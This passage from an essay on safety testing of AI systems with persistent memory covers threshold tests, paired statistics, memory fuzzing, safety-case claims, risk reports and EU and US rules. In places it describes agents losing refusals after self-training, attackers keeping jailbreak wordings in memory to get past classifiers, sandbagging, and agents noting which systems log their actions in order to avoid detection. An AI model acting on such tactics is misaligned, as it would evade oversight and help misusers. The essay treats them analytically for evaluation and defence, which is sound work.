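Systems that update their own weights would be harder to correct. Shao and colleagues compared several open-weight models before and after they trained on tasks they had generated themselves. Safety declined in every model, even though the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. In one case, extra safety training raised the share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original level. Another agent, which operates a computer, stopped refusing harmful instructions that it had refused before. The models were fairly small, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and a large company would probably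 put more effort into safety training between updates. The decline was also gradual, unlike the customer service agent's sudden collapse, so regular tests would be more likely to catch it early.

None of these experiments tested the most worrying possibility, which is that an agent reflects on its past work, adopts an aim that nobody gave it and writes notes to protect that aim from correction. They also did not test whether a harmful lesson learned from one customer would spread to others through a shared memory store, which would not require a new aim.

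## How to run a threshold test on a system with memory

No published standard seems to fully describe how to test whether a system with memory has reached a capability threshold, but most of the parts exist. Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested how agents behaved with frozen copies of a growing memory store, and the same design can measure capability. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose running a system through many simulated histories and testing it along the way. In the EU's Code of Practice, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* has rules on elicitation, safety margins and repeat tests. The experiments on memory suggest how to fill the gaps.

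| Step | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 1. List the memory configurations that users will have | The Code's rule that tests match the expected context of use |
| 2. Build several memory states: an empty one, one from long ordinary use, one that an expert has edited and one that a motivated misuser has built | The Code's rule on matching misusers' skill; experiments in which the gain depended on who wrote the notes |
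| 3. Freeze each state | Al-Tawaha and colleagues; Pacchiardi and colleagues |
| 4. Run the same tasks on every state with equal computation | Statistical work on paired tests; Anthropic's RNA design test, which changed notes and computation together |
| 5. Plot success against accumulated experience | Al-Tawaha and colleagues; Pacchiardi and colleagues |
| 6. Compare the threshold with the upper confidence limit for the strongest state | Experiments in which some memory systems helped and others did harm, since an attacker can choose between them |
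| 7. Add a margin if the curve is still rising | The Code's rule on safety margins |
| 8. Name the changes that require a new test | The Code's rules on updates |

### Choosing the memory states

Testers need to know whether memory is on by default, how much it can hold, whether colleagues share it, and whether users can edit or import notes. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), which discusses harms that build up over many conversations, recommends testing the configuration that the company deploys. No list of configurations can be complete for an open-weight model, but testers should at least include the best public memory systems.

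The empty store provides the baseline. A cyber test might build the store for long ordinary use from sixty sessions of routine maintenance on a company's servers. An expert can then improve a copy of that store by correcting mistakes, deleting stale notes and adding what is missing. It's better to edit the full store than to replace it with a summary, since IBM's twelve-rule summary lost most of the benefit of the longer set. A red team could build the misuser's store over several weeks by collecting useful notes through sessions that each look harmless, trying several memory designs and keeping the one that works best.

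Testers should build several memory stores of each kind from different histories. Running a hundred tasks on one store can give a precise result for that store, but testers may still learn little about the next customer's. Testers also can't identify the strongest store by reading them. In *LiveMACE* (2026), a test of AI agents in financial markets, Gemini built the largest store and its notes scored 0.938 for quality, but it scored lowest of any model, 0.497, for how well it used them.

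Realistic ordinary use is hard to simulate. The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that a synthetic memory store can be as large as a real one but lack the chains of cause and effect that form over months. For example, a failed backup might lead to a new password rule, which might lead to a workaround that an attacker could exploit. The essay describes building an equivalent memory before release as impractical, but expresses cautious optimism that simpler tests will be good enough when the memory is text and is limited in how much it can change.

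Real histories would solve this problem, but they contain private messages and confidential code. A company could copy its own employees' memory stores with their consent. Anthropic's staff already use new models with memory files before release, so some suitable stores probably exist. A business customer could also run the tests on its own computers and send back only the scores. Neither option gives a random sample of users, but both are more realistic than an invented history. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* notes that a simulated user's trust or distress doesn't show how a person would react, so tests of manipulation need human participants in any case.

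In biology, the expert's store could itself be dangerous. A well-edited set of notes on producing a pathogen would be small, easy to copy and useful with any model. Testers can avoid creating one by using a harmless stand-in, as Hong and colleagues did with their virus, and measuring how much expert notes help with that. But the result applies to the real task only if notes help about as much with it. *AI Sandboxes* (2026), a framework for interpreting contained experiments, proposes that a claim about deployment should be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it needs. By that rule, thousands of runs can't make up for a poor stand-in. If testers do need real notes, they should keep them offline, limit who can read them, delete them afterwards and keep them out of training data.

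The choice of states will always be partly arbitrary, and two careful teams could build different "ordinary" stores and reach different conclusions. The UK's AI Security Institute calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and says that current methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks. Testers can reduce the problem by recording how they will build each store before they see any results and by reporting every state. Basing the decision on the strongest state also helps, because a company can't lower the result by adding weak ones. The company could still leave out a strong state, which is a good reason to have an outside evaluator build at least one store.

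### Running the tasks

A read-only store, like the one Al-Tawaha and colleagues used, works for short requests. But an attack on a network can take many hours, and a deployed agent would take notes as it went. Testers can instead give each attempt its own copy of the frozen store, let the agent write to that copy, and delete it afterwards. In *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong*, Meng, Tang and colleagues (2026) used such copies to study memory failures. When a product didn't allow copying, they recreated the store by replaying its whole history in a new session. Deleting the copies also keeps records of the test out of the agent's memory, which matters because such records made models look safer in Fan and colleagues' experiment.

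Tests with frozen stores miss mistakes that build up over time. In *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026), a benchmark for persistent assistants, memory and the state of the apps carry over from one session to the next. If an assistant wrongly deletes a file in session 3, it has to work without that file in session 9. This is a more realistic test of a long campaign, such as an attack that lasts for months. But one early mistake can affect everything that follows, so results vary more and are harder to explain. A sensible compromise is to base the decision mainly on tests with frozen stores and run a few full campaigns as a check.

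Before the main runs, testers should confirm that the memory works. They can store a harmless fact, such as the name of an invented server, and ask for it in a new session. This takes minutes and would have caught the bug that left IBM's memory store empty.

Equal computation is hard to arrange because reading a large store can use many extra tokens, as it did in IBM's test. Testers should therefore give the agent with an empty store the same token limit as the agent with notes, and report how many tokens each one used.

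Building the store also used computation. If sixty practice sessions used 1 million tokens each, that comes to 600,000 tokens for each of 100 test tasks. Testers could add a condition in which the agent has an empty store and 600,000 extra tokens per task. If this agent does as well as the agent with notes, the company could leave out the memory in later tests of similar tasks and use larger token limits instead. If it does worse, the notes contain something that extra work during the test can't replace.

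### Using the same tasks with and without notes

Suppose a system solves 40% of cyber tasks with an empty store and 52% with sixty sessions of notes. If testers ran each condition on a separate set of 100 tasks, the standard error of the 12-point gain would be

√(0.40 × 0.60/100 + 0.52 × 0.48/100) = 7.0 points.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about ±13.7 points, so the true effect could be anything from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 25.7. This result doesn't establish whether the notes helped.

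Now suppose both conditions used the same 100 tasks, with these results:

| | Solved with notes | Failed with notes |
|---|---|---|
| Solved without notes | 32 | 8 |
| Failed without notes | 20 | 40 |

The success rates are still 40% and 52%, but the standard error is now

√((0.20 + 0.08 − 0.12²)/100) = 5.2 points.

The interval shrinks to about ±10.1 points. It now runs from 1.9 to 22.1 and no longer includes zero, which is reasonable evidence that the notes helped.

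If each condition used a separate set of tasks, the agent with notes might have received easier ones. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares using separate sets to judging two students by exams from different years. When both conditions use the same tasks, a hard task is hard in both. The 72 tasks with the same result each time don't show which condition is better, so the comparison depends on the other 28. If notes made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 would occur about 3.6% of the time.

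A general formula shows when pairing helps. With success rates p and q in the two conditions, the variance of the difference on one task is

p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) − 2ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)),

as Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, explains. Here ρ is the correlation between success in one condition and success in the other. Separate task sets make ρ zero, while in the example it is about 0.46. Across 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that a paired test typically needed 2.15 times fewer questions than an unpaired one. In the example, it needs about 1.8 times fewer.

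Even with pairing, the gain could be anywhere from 2 to 22 points. Testers would need about 145 paired tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 12 points, or 267 tasks in each set if the sets were separate.

Some of the 28 changed results could also be due to chance, since results varied even between IBM's identical runs. These random changes go in both directions, so they don't create a false gain on average, but they widen the interval. Running every task several times and averaging the results reduces this randomness. In Wang's example of a benchmark with 164 coding questions, a difference between two models has to be about 11 points to be statistically significant with an unpaired test, 8 points with a paired test, and 2 to 4 points when testers also average repeated runs.

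The calculation treats the tasks as independent, which they often aren't. If the 100 tasks consist of ten attacks on each of ten practice networks, one useful note about a network could help with all ten attacks on it. Kotawala found a similar problem in MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions in 14 subjects. Of the nine pairs of neighbouring models in the top ten, the benchmark couldn't reliably separate four before allowing for the grouping by subject, and six after. Testers should therefore use many networks and treat each one as a group when calculating the interval.

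### From scores to a decision

Pairing gives a better estimate of what memory adds, but a threshold concerns the level the system reaches. Suppose the company's threshold is a 60% success rate, which is above both scores. With an empty store, the upper end of the 95% interval is 49.6%, so the company would clear the model after a memoryless test. With notes, the upper end is 61.8%, so the company can't rule out that the system has reached the threshold. If the success rate with notes stayed at 52%, the company would need about 150 tasks to bring the upper end down to 60%.

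The decision should rest on the state in which the system scores highest, since an attacker can choose that state. The highest of several uncertain scores tends to be partly luck, so this rule will sometimes make a system look more dangerous than it is. That seems acceptable, since the company can run more tasks if it suspects the score is too high.

Testing more states doesn't require a stricter confidence level for each one. The company clears the system only if every state's upper limit is below the threshold, so an extra state can only make clearance harder. But to claim that memory helped in one of ten states, testers would have to correct for the number of comparisons, as Kotawala does for leaderboards, because one success in ten could easily be chance.

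Customers will keep adding notes after the test, so the company also needs to know whether success is still rising. Suppose the system solves 40%, 44%, 48% and 52% of tasks with 0, 20, 40 and 60 sessions of notes. That is a rise of 4 points every 20 sessions. If some customers will reach 120 sessions before the next test, a straight line would add another 12 points, and the upper limit would rise from about 62% to 74%. The margin is the slope multiplied by the extra experience:

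margin = 0.2 points per session × 60 sessions = 12 points.

If the scores were instead 40%, 49%, 52% and 52%, the curve would have flattened and a small margin might be enough. But with 100 tasks, each score is uncertain by about 10 points, so testers can't reliably distinguish a slow rise from no rise. The cautious choice is to assume the curve is still rising unless the data clearly show otherwise.

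A straight line can also miss a sudden change. *Understanding Stage-Wise Utility-Risk Trade-offs in LLM Agent Memory* (2026), which compares agents with clean and poisoned memories, found a threshold-like jump in risk at the stage where a system writes to memory. Shao and colleagues' customer service agent was safe for many rounds before its behavior collapsed. Both results concern safety rather than capability, but one note containing a working script could plausibly cause a jump in capability too. Testing at more points along the curve makes such a jump easier to spot.

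The European Commission's chapter requires a safety margin that allows for improvements after the test and for tests that failed to bring out the model's full capabilities, but it doesn't give a number. A margin based on the curve covers only gains from longer use of the same memory system. Better memory designs need a separate allowance, which could be measured using Davidson and colleagues' compute-equivalent gain.

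The test report should also state when its result stops being valid. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) recommends this, along with clear triggers for a new test, for systems whose weights keep changing. A validity limit is also useful for systems with text memory, where the company can set it in sessions instead of months. The company can enforce the limit by capping each memory store at the largest size it tested.

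Under the Code, companies must update their risk assessment when a model's capabilities, tools or uses change materially. If they make the change themselves, they have to finish the new assessment before releasing it. For a system with memory, changes that should require a new test include:

- a larger store, or a new way of writing or retrieving notes
- notes that several users or organisations share
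- a new model that reads stores an older model built
- a move from a chat product to an always-on agent
- signs that customers' stores work better than the ones in the test

### Simulated histories and forecasts

Sixty sessions of one company's maintenance work are only one possible history. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose trajectory sandboxes, in which evaluators run a system through many long histories in parallel. The evaluators can write the requests themselves, simulate users who react to what the system does, or let the system choose its next task. The system receives feedback and updates its memory as it would in normal use. At regular intervals, the evaluators suspend its learning and test its capabilities and conduct, which produces a separate curve for each history.

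Existing test environments are only a starting point. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) argues that environments such as WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on websites, don't systematically cover failures that unfold over time. It proposes software that generates families of replayable hostile histories and finds a minimal example of each failure.

Evaluators could use the sandbox results to train a predictive monitor, which uses a system's current state and upcoming inputs to forecast its later behaviour, including whether a capability will pass a threshold. One training example might consist of the memory store after 20 sessions, the requests in the next 40, and the test result at session 60. The monitor should also give its uncertainty and flag histories that are becoming hard to predict or look like deliberate manipulation. A company could then test only the customers' systems that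 the monitor flags. Pacchiardi and colleagues give an example that predicts a model's behaviour within a single context window, but they don't report a working monitor for persistent memory.

They describe two fundamental obstacles. One is sensitivity to small differences. Suppose two assistants have almost identical stores, but one saved a note about a failed approach and the other didn't. They may then try different things, learn different lessons and drift further apart. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, a small difference d₀ grows roughly as

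d(n) = d₀e^(λn),

where n is the number of steps and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, sets how quickly it grows. If the difference doubled every 10 sessions, one that started at 0.1% of its maximum size would reach the maximum after about 100 sessions. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about 33 sessions.

The other obstacle is that a system may have several stable end states, called attractors, some of which it may never reach in a sandbox. Stored notes affect what an agent retrieves and does next, which affects what it stores, so a habit can reinforce itself. One agent might save a successful attack script and keep improving it, while another saves a note that such work is off limits and never returns to it. If 1% of realistic histories lead to a dangerous end state, a test of 100 simulated histories has a 37% chance of missing it, and a test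 of 300 has a 5% chance. But with a million users, 1% is 10,000 people, and an attacker can look for the dangerous state on purpose.

Evaluators can use one or two histories to show that either problem exists, but no number of good results can prove that it doesn't. Pacchiardi and colleagues say it is still an open question how severe both problems are, and they want evaluators to start investigating with today's systems. They also suggest designs that would help, such as update rules that bring similar histories closer together, limits on how much experience a system accumulates, and circuit breakers that pause or undo learning. Limits and circuit breakers should be fairly easy to apply to text memory, because the company can restore an old copy of it.

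These obstacles make it hard to predict which memory store a customer will end up with, but testers can still measure what a system can do with a particular frozen store. A threshold test can therefore work without good forecasts, provided testers find the strongest stores.

### Searching for strong stores automatically

Software could help with that search. In fuzzing, a software security method, one program feeds another many slightly altered inputs and checks for failures. Meng and colleagues applied it to memory with a tool called U-Fuzz. It starts from saved stores and changes either the user's request or the store, for example by rewording a question, updating a fact or deleting a note. It then checks whether the system's behaviour changed as it should. If someone's address has changed, the system should rank the new one above the old one.

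U-Fuzz decides what to try next by keeping changes that make the system retrieve new notes or new combinations of notes. In 8,000 runs on each of four memory systems, using a benchmark of long conversations, it found on average between 45 and 73 different failures per system, compared with 13 to 22 for random changes. A search that only tried to reach as many notes as possible found 28 to 31. On one system, A-Mem, that search reached 54% of the notes and U-Fuzz reached 55%, but U-Fuzz found more than twice as many failures. U-Fuzz also found more failures than simpler methods when it had only the final answers, so an outside evaluator might be able to use such a tool without access to a product's internals.

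U-Fuzz looks for misuse of correct notes. A threshold test for dangerous capabilities would need a different goal, such as finding changes to the store that raise the success rate on practice attacks. Nobody seems to have published such a search for a dangerous field. The search would produce notes that help with real attacks, so testers would have to protect them as carefully as an expert's notes.

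Testers would also need fresh tasks for the final measurement. Suppose they try 1,000 stores on the same 20 tasks, and every store gives a true success rate of 40%. There is about an 80% chance that at least one will score 15 out of 20 or better by luck. Reporting 75% for that store would overstate the danger. And since testers can't try every possible store, a low score from the best one they find doesn't prove that no other store would score higher.

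### Cost and cheaper tests

A large AI company can afford a full test when the tasks run on computers. Suppose testers use ordinary stores with 20, 40 and 60 sessions, an expert's store and a misuser's store, and build three versions of each. With the empty store, they have 16 states. Running 100 tasks five times on each state takes 8,000 runs, which would cost about $80,000 at $10 each, the average for AISI's long cyber runs. Building the stores would add to the cost, especially because of the experts' time.

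Time could be a bigger constraint. The Code considers at least 20 working days appropriate for most tests of the most serious risks. A real user would need 12 weeks to complete 60 sessions at one per working day. Software can run simulated sessions one after another, but trials with people are much harder. A laboratory trial comparing four memory states, with about 290 people per group, would need about 1,160 people.

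Developers can't feasibly test every customer's system. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan imagines every Fortune 500 company having its own model that learns about the business and updates every minute. Current evaluations are too expensive to repeat that often, and a system that keeps learning might adapt to the tests. Chan therefore calls for cheap, fast tests that developers can run frequently. Adaptation is less of a problem for systems with text memory, because testers can use a copy of the memory for each test and delete it afterward.

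A company that already treats the model as having crossed the threshold doesn't need a memory test for the threshold decision. If the model is far below the threshold, a screening test is enough. Suppose a system with an empty memory store solves 15 of 100 tasks and the threshold is 60%. Testers could repeat a random 30 of the 85 failed tasks with the expert's store. If the system still solves none, they can be about 95% confident that the expert's notes would help with fewer than 10% of such tasks. That would add at most about 8 points, leaving the system far below 60% even allowing for uncertainty in the first result. If it solves several of the 30, the company should run the full test.

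The expert's store is the best choice for screening, because failing with good notes is more informative than failing with ordinary ones. Screening works less well when the useful knowledge is local, and it isn't precise enough for a model near the threshold.

The Code allows lighter tests of this kind between full assessments. Companies choose when to run them based on factors such as time, computation and user access, and could also consider the number of sessions that customers have accumulated. The Code also lets companies do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed, based partly on benchmark scores. If those benchmarks start with an empty store, a new model could match the old one's scores and still make much better use of notes. Companies could check this with little effort by running both models on the same 30 tasks with the same expert's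 store.

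## How a safety case should cover memory

To justify releasing a system it has tested with several memory stores, a developer has to argue that the test scores apply to whatever customers and attackers will use. An inability argument does this through a chain of claims, each supporting the one above it. Memory can undermine a claim near the bottom of the chain. For that claim, one published template relies on an assumption with no evidence behind it.

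### From a general claim to a test score

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote that template for cyberattacks. In simplified form, the developer claims that:

1. The system poses no unacceptable cyber risk if the developer releases it.
2. This is true both of conventional attacks, which use known techniques, and of novel ones.
3. For conventional attacks, the system can't raise a weak attacker to the level of a stronger one. In the worked example, the weak attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, whose target is national infrastructure.
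4. The system scores below set thresholds on capture-the-flag tasks that involve finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.
5. Those tasks and thresholds are good indicators of what the system could do in a real attack.
6. The testers ran the tasks in ways that match how an attacker would use the system, for instance through conversation or as an agent.
7. The scores are accurate, and the testers did not elicit too little.

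The last claim is that the tested system is at least as capable as the deployed one. This claim can fail if the model sandbags, or if the testers put in less effort or skill than the attacker foreseeably could, which Goemans and colleagues call "prosaic underelicitation". The template assumes that these are all the key sources of under-elicitation, and Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that they leave this assumption unsupported.

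Prosaic underelicitation covers some of the problem with memory. The technical non-expert attacker in the template has up to $1,000 and several weeks. Long cyber runs cost about $10 on average in AISI's tests, so this attacker could pay for about 100 runs and keep notes from all of them. Testers who start every run with an empty memory store have therefore done less than even this weak attacker could.

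But some useful notes aren't written by the attacker, such as those an attacker finds after taking over an administrator's account. Because of these notes, the deployed system could be more capable than the tested one even if the testers matched the attacker's skill and the model performed at its full ability during testing. The safety case therefore needs a separate claim about memory.

### Three claims about memory

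The developer could claim that no memory state an attacker could reach would take the system past the thresholds. No single test can show this, but three narrower claims together would support it.

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| **Configurations.** The tests included a store at least as useful for the dangerous tasks as any that an attacker could build, import or take over | A list of the product's memory settings and the best public memory tools; scores with the strongest store; a store built by an outside team | A better memory tool; a real store that beats the tested ones |
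| **Growth.** Until the next test, no store will grow beyond the range that the tests and the safety margin cover | Scores at several store sizes; a cap that the software enforces | A sudden jump in scores; a way round the cap; a better method of retrieving notes |
| **Sharing.** No user's system can draw on other users' notes, unless the tests covered a shared store of that kind | Access rules; failed attempts to retrieve planted text from another account; tests with pooled notes | A leak between accounts; a shared library of skills |

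The claim about configurations is the hardest to support. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can show what a system can do but can never set an upper limit on its abilities. In one of their examples, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the instances of a common software flaw in a benchmark. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt and 100% with several attempts. Although that scaffold wasn't a memory store, a better memory design could invalidate the claim in the same way.

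They also argue that a misuse case doesn't need a true upper limit. Testers only have to get more out of the system than attackers can, which may be possible if the testers can fine-tune the model and the attackers can't. Stolen or published weights would remove this advantage. A developer therefore doesn't have to find the best possible memory store, only a better one than its attackers could obtain. A company with a good security team could plausibly do this against a lone criminal.

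The safety case would be much harder to make if the adversary were a government. Goemans and colleagues point out that a state might own a private database of vulnerabilities, which would make its fine-tuning better than the testers'. The same database would also make excellent notes for the model. They suggest setting thresholds low enough that some improvement after release would still not be dangerous.

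The claims about growth and sharing depend on each other. If each user's store holds at most 60 sessions but 1,000 users can pool their notes, the pool could draw on 60,000 sessions. That would be far more than any store the developer had tested, even though every user stayed within the cap. So the growth claim should count all the sessions that contributed to a store, whoever ran them.

Technical separation also can't stop people from passing notes to each other. Someone could post good attack notes on a forum, and others could load them in their first session. The sharing claim can only cover what the product does by itself, so the claim about configurations has to assume that attackers will import each other's notes.

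More claims mean more places where the case can fail. The template treats each claim as simply true or false, but Goemans and colleagues suggest that future versions could assign probabilities. Suppose a developer is 95% sure that the testers' effort was adequate and 95% sure that the model wasn't sandbagging. If these are independent, it can be about 90% sure of both. With three memory claims at 95% each, its confidence falls to

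0.95⁵ = 77%.

If the claims are not independent, the figure could be anywhere between 75% and 95%. The system is no more dangerous than before. The shorter case only looked stronger because it treated the memory claims as certain.

### Why the gap matters for current models

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses eight claims to argue that the risk from misaligned models is low. One is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. The report also lists a limitation of this argument, which is that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes.

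In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

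If the risk is thought to be low mainly because the model's capabilities are limited, any capability that the tests missed weakens that argument. Memory could well add to covert capabilities in particular. An agent that has worked in a company's code for months may have notes on which systems record its actions and which changes a person will review. A test in an unfamiliar environment with an empty memory store would miss the effect of such notes. Anthropic's observations of its own staff at work offer some protection against this omission, but nobody has published an estimate of how much memory files add to a model's ability to avoid detection.

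There is also less room for error than before. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 before release, using 38 of its hardest software tasks, and still couldn't set an upper limit on the model's capabilities. It judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but that judgment was based partly on the trend in earlier models and on information from Anthropic.

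METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) covers a different threat, and METR had much greater access to internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. For a model that close to a threshold, even the modest gains that memory produced in tests on everyday apps could change whether it is judged to have crossed.

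### When the case rests on safeguards

Once a model is clearly capable of causing serious harm, the developer has to argue that something stops people from using it that way. Anthropic released Fable 5 on this basis. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems, detect requests about cybersecurity and most of biology and chemistry, and a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers them instead. In its launch post, Anthropic reported that outside testers had found no universal jailbreak (a general way round the safeguards) in more than 1,000 hours of testing. The UK's AISI had made progress towards one in a short test.

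This kind of case is less sensitive to unmeasured capability. If the classifiers block every attempt at an attack, it doesn't matter much whether notes would have made the attack 10 percentage points more likely to succeed. The developer instead has to show that the safeguards work just as well when the system has a full memory store. They might not, for several reasons. For example, Shao and colleagues found that useful experience can make an agent refuse less often.

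A memory store can also preserve what an attacker learns about the safeguards. In one of Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker had 400 turns to get help with a short cyber task, and it could restart or rewind whenever the classifiers blocked it. A real attacker could save a record of which wordings had worked and continue for months. They could also use the notes to combine pieces of a harmful project from sessions that each looked harmless.

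If Opus 4.8, the weaker fallback model, can read the same memory store as Fable 5, it may use notes that Fable 5 wrote in earlier, permitted sessions to answer a blocked request. Its score with an empty store would then understate what people can get from it. Testers can check this by testing Opus 4.8 with a store that Fable 5 has built.

Notes saved while a safeguard is failing can also remain after it is fixed. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and revised its risk rating for existing chemical and biological weapons as a result. Fixing such a gap is enough to stop further help if the product has no memory. If it does have memory, anything useful that the system saved during those eleven months would still be in users' stores, and the developer would have to search them too.

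Anthropic retains all traffic with Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms. It says this will help it detect new jailbreaks and attacks that operate across many requests. It has promised to log every time a person looks at the data, delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases, and not train new models on it.

Anthropic keeps requests for 30 days, but many memory stores last longer. If someone runs one session each working day, Anthropic would have only about the last 21 sessions. An attacker could do the most revealing work in the first month and rely on the notes afterwards. However, whenever the system loads an old note, its text becomes part of a new request, which Anthropic keeps for another 30 days. A monitor that reads the whole context window could therefore still find the parts of the plan that the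 attacker was using. It would miss notes that the system hadn't loaded recently, so scanning the memory store as well would give better coverage.

### Limits on what a store can hold

A developer can also make the claims about memory easier to support by restricting the memory. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, recommend treating memory as a privileged part of the system, with controls on writing, keeping, retrieving and deleting notes. Their paper is a perspective piece that draws on other research and doesn't test how well these controls work together.

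A cap on memory size directly supports the claim about growth, but size is a poor measure of usefulness. A working attack script may be smaller than a week of meeting notes. The cap therefore helps most if the developer has tested the model with a memory store that an expert filled to the limit with the best material available.

A limit on the age of notes is also useful. If notes expire after 30 days and a customer runs two sessions a day, the store holds notes from at most 60 sessions. But many memory systems regularly rewrite and merge their notes. If rewriting a note resets its date, information from January could stay in the store all year. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that every note carry a label showing where it came from. If the label also recorded the date of the original session, the software could apply the age limit from that date.

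They would also separate sensitive notes by user, task and level of privilege, and turn off retrieval across users and tasks by default. Most individual customers would lose little from separation between users, but separation between tasks stops the system from applying lessons from one project to the next, which is a large part of what makes memory valuable. A developer might reasonably restrict notes from security work this way, but not notes from ordinary office work.

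Software can search a memory store for passwords or attack code, but it is much harder to tell from a note's wording how an agent will behave after reading it, as Liang and colleagues found with permissions. For this reason, Kasneci and Kasneci would require a separate check before old, untrusted or out-of-context notes can influence a high-impact action. They also suggest measuring how often planted content spreads to later sessions and how often an attacker can extract sensitive notes. A safety case could report both measurements.

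All of these limits depend on the developer controlling the software. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove the caps and join the stores. A safety case for such a model can't rely on the limits, and has to show that the model stays below the threshold with any memory system attackers could attach to it.

### Deleting a note and undoing a weight change

When a limit fails and a system retrieves a harmful document, the developer can at least delete the document. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative contrasts this with systems that learn by changing their weights. To remove something harmful that such a system has learned, the developer would have to alter exactly the right parameters, and nobody knows how to do this reliably.

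Changes to text memory are easier to undo than changes to a model's weights, but the difference is one of degree. A developer can undo weight changes by restoring a saved copy of the model, but it then loses everything else the model has learned since. Text memory can cause similar trouble on a smaller scale. If a system has merged a harmful note into five summaries, deleting the note leaves the summaries in place. Deletion also can't recover a file that a user has exported. A developer can deal with most of this, apart from the exported copies, by keeping regular snapshots and recording which notes went into which summaries.

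Weight changes can also damage the safeguards, because a model's learned tendency to refuse harmful requests is stored in the same weights as everything else it learned. The initiative gives the example of users who object to a refusal by saying they work in security. Most of them are telling the truth, so a coding assistant that learns from satisfied users may gradually refuse less, even if no one attacks it.

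It lists four possible responses, none of them fully developed:

- limits on how far a system may drift from its tested state before someone has to test it again
- detailed logs of what the system has learned
- a division between stable parts that encode safe behaviour and parts that keep learning
- continuous certification, in which regulators can see how the system is behaving at any time

Systems with text memory already have something close to the division between parts, and logs are simple when each change is a line of text. A safety case for such a system can therefore make stronger claims about tracing and reversing what the system has learned. If the developer later switches to a system that learns by updating its weights, the safety case will need new arguments for those claims and new test results.

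### Updating the case after release

Goemans and colleagues already include some provision for change. Because nobody can list novel cyberattacks in advance, their template relies on monitoring after release, a protocol for revising the case and an emergency protocol for taking the system offline. They acknowledge that harm could happen faster than the developer can respond, and that developers have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product.

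The developer can switch off the memory store and leave the model running, which returns customers to roughly the system that a test without memory covers. This would annoy people who depend on their stored notes, but it would cost the company far less than withdrawing the model, so the company is more likely to do it. The safety case could state in advance which results would lead to this step.

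Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, describe how a company might use a safety case that it keeps updating. The safety case's writer sends it to a red team, which either returns it with criticism or passes it to the decision-maker. After the model's release, staff can consult the safety case when something goes wrong. In one of their examples, someone posts a jailbreak on social media, and the company checks whether its safety case already covers it.

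The same process would work for a leaked memory file. Suppose someone posts one that seems to make the company's agent much better at breaking into networks. The response team could load it and rerun the tasks from the original test. If the agent scored no higher than it did with the strongest memory store already tested, the claim about configurations would still hold. If it scored higher, that claim would have failed, and the company could decide whether to block the file, lower the cap or turn memory off.

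Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think this still begins too late. In aviation and other safety-critical industries, engineers develop a safety case from the start of the design until the product is retired. According to the paper, an aircraft engine is safe to use because of careful decisions throughout its development, and testing is only one part of the evidence. It says too much of the work on AI is limited to checking whether a finished model has failed a test.

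Memory is a good example of why safety should be considered early. A company that considers it while designing the memory feature can choose separate stores, dated notes and a cap. If the company waits until just before launch, it can only measure what its engineers have already built.

### Legal duties when a system changes

The EU's Code of Practice comes fairly close to requiring an updated safety case. Companies that sign its safety chapter must explain in a report why a model's risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. They must update the report if they have reason to believe something has materially undermined the explanation. For their most capable models on the market, they must also update it at least every six months, with some exceptions.

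A new memory feature could easily trigger an update, since it may well count as a material change in the model's tools. It is less clear whether gradual growth in customers' stores would trigger one, since the company hasn't changed anything. The company could remove the doubt by naming a store size as one of the conditions, for example by saying that its explanation holds only while no store contains notes from more than 60 sessions.

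US state law is less specific. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, requires large developers to publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Each developer explains in its own safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. The law defines a frontier model partly by the computing power used in training, so a developer could argue that a larger memory store leaves the model unmodified. New York's RAISE Act takes a broadly similar approach.

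### The charge that safety cases are paperwork

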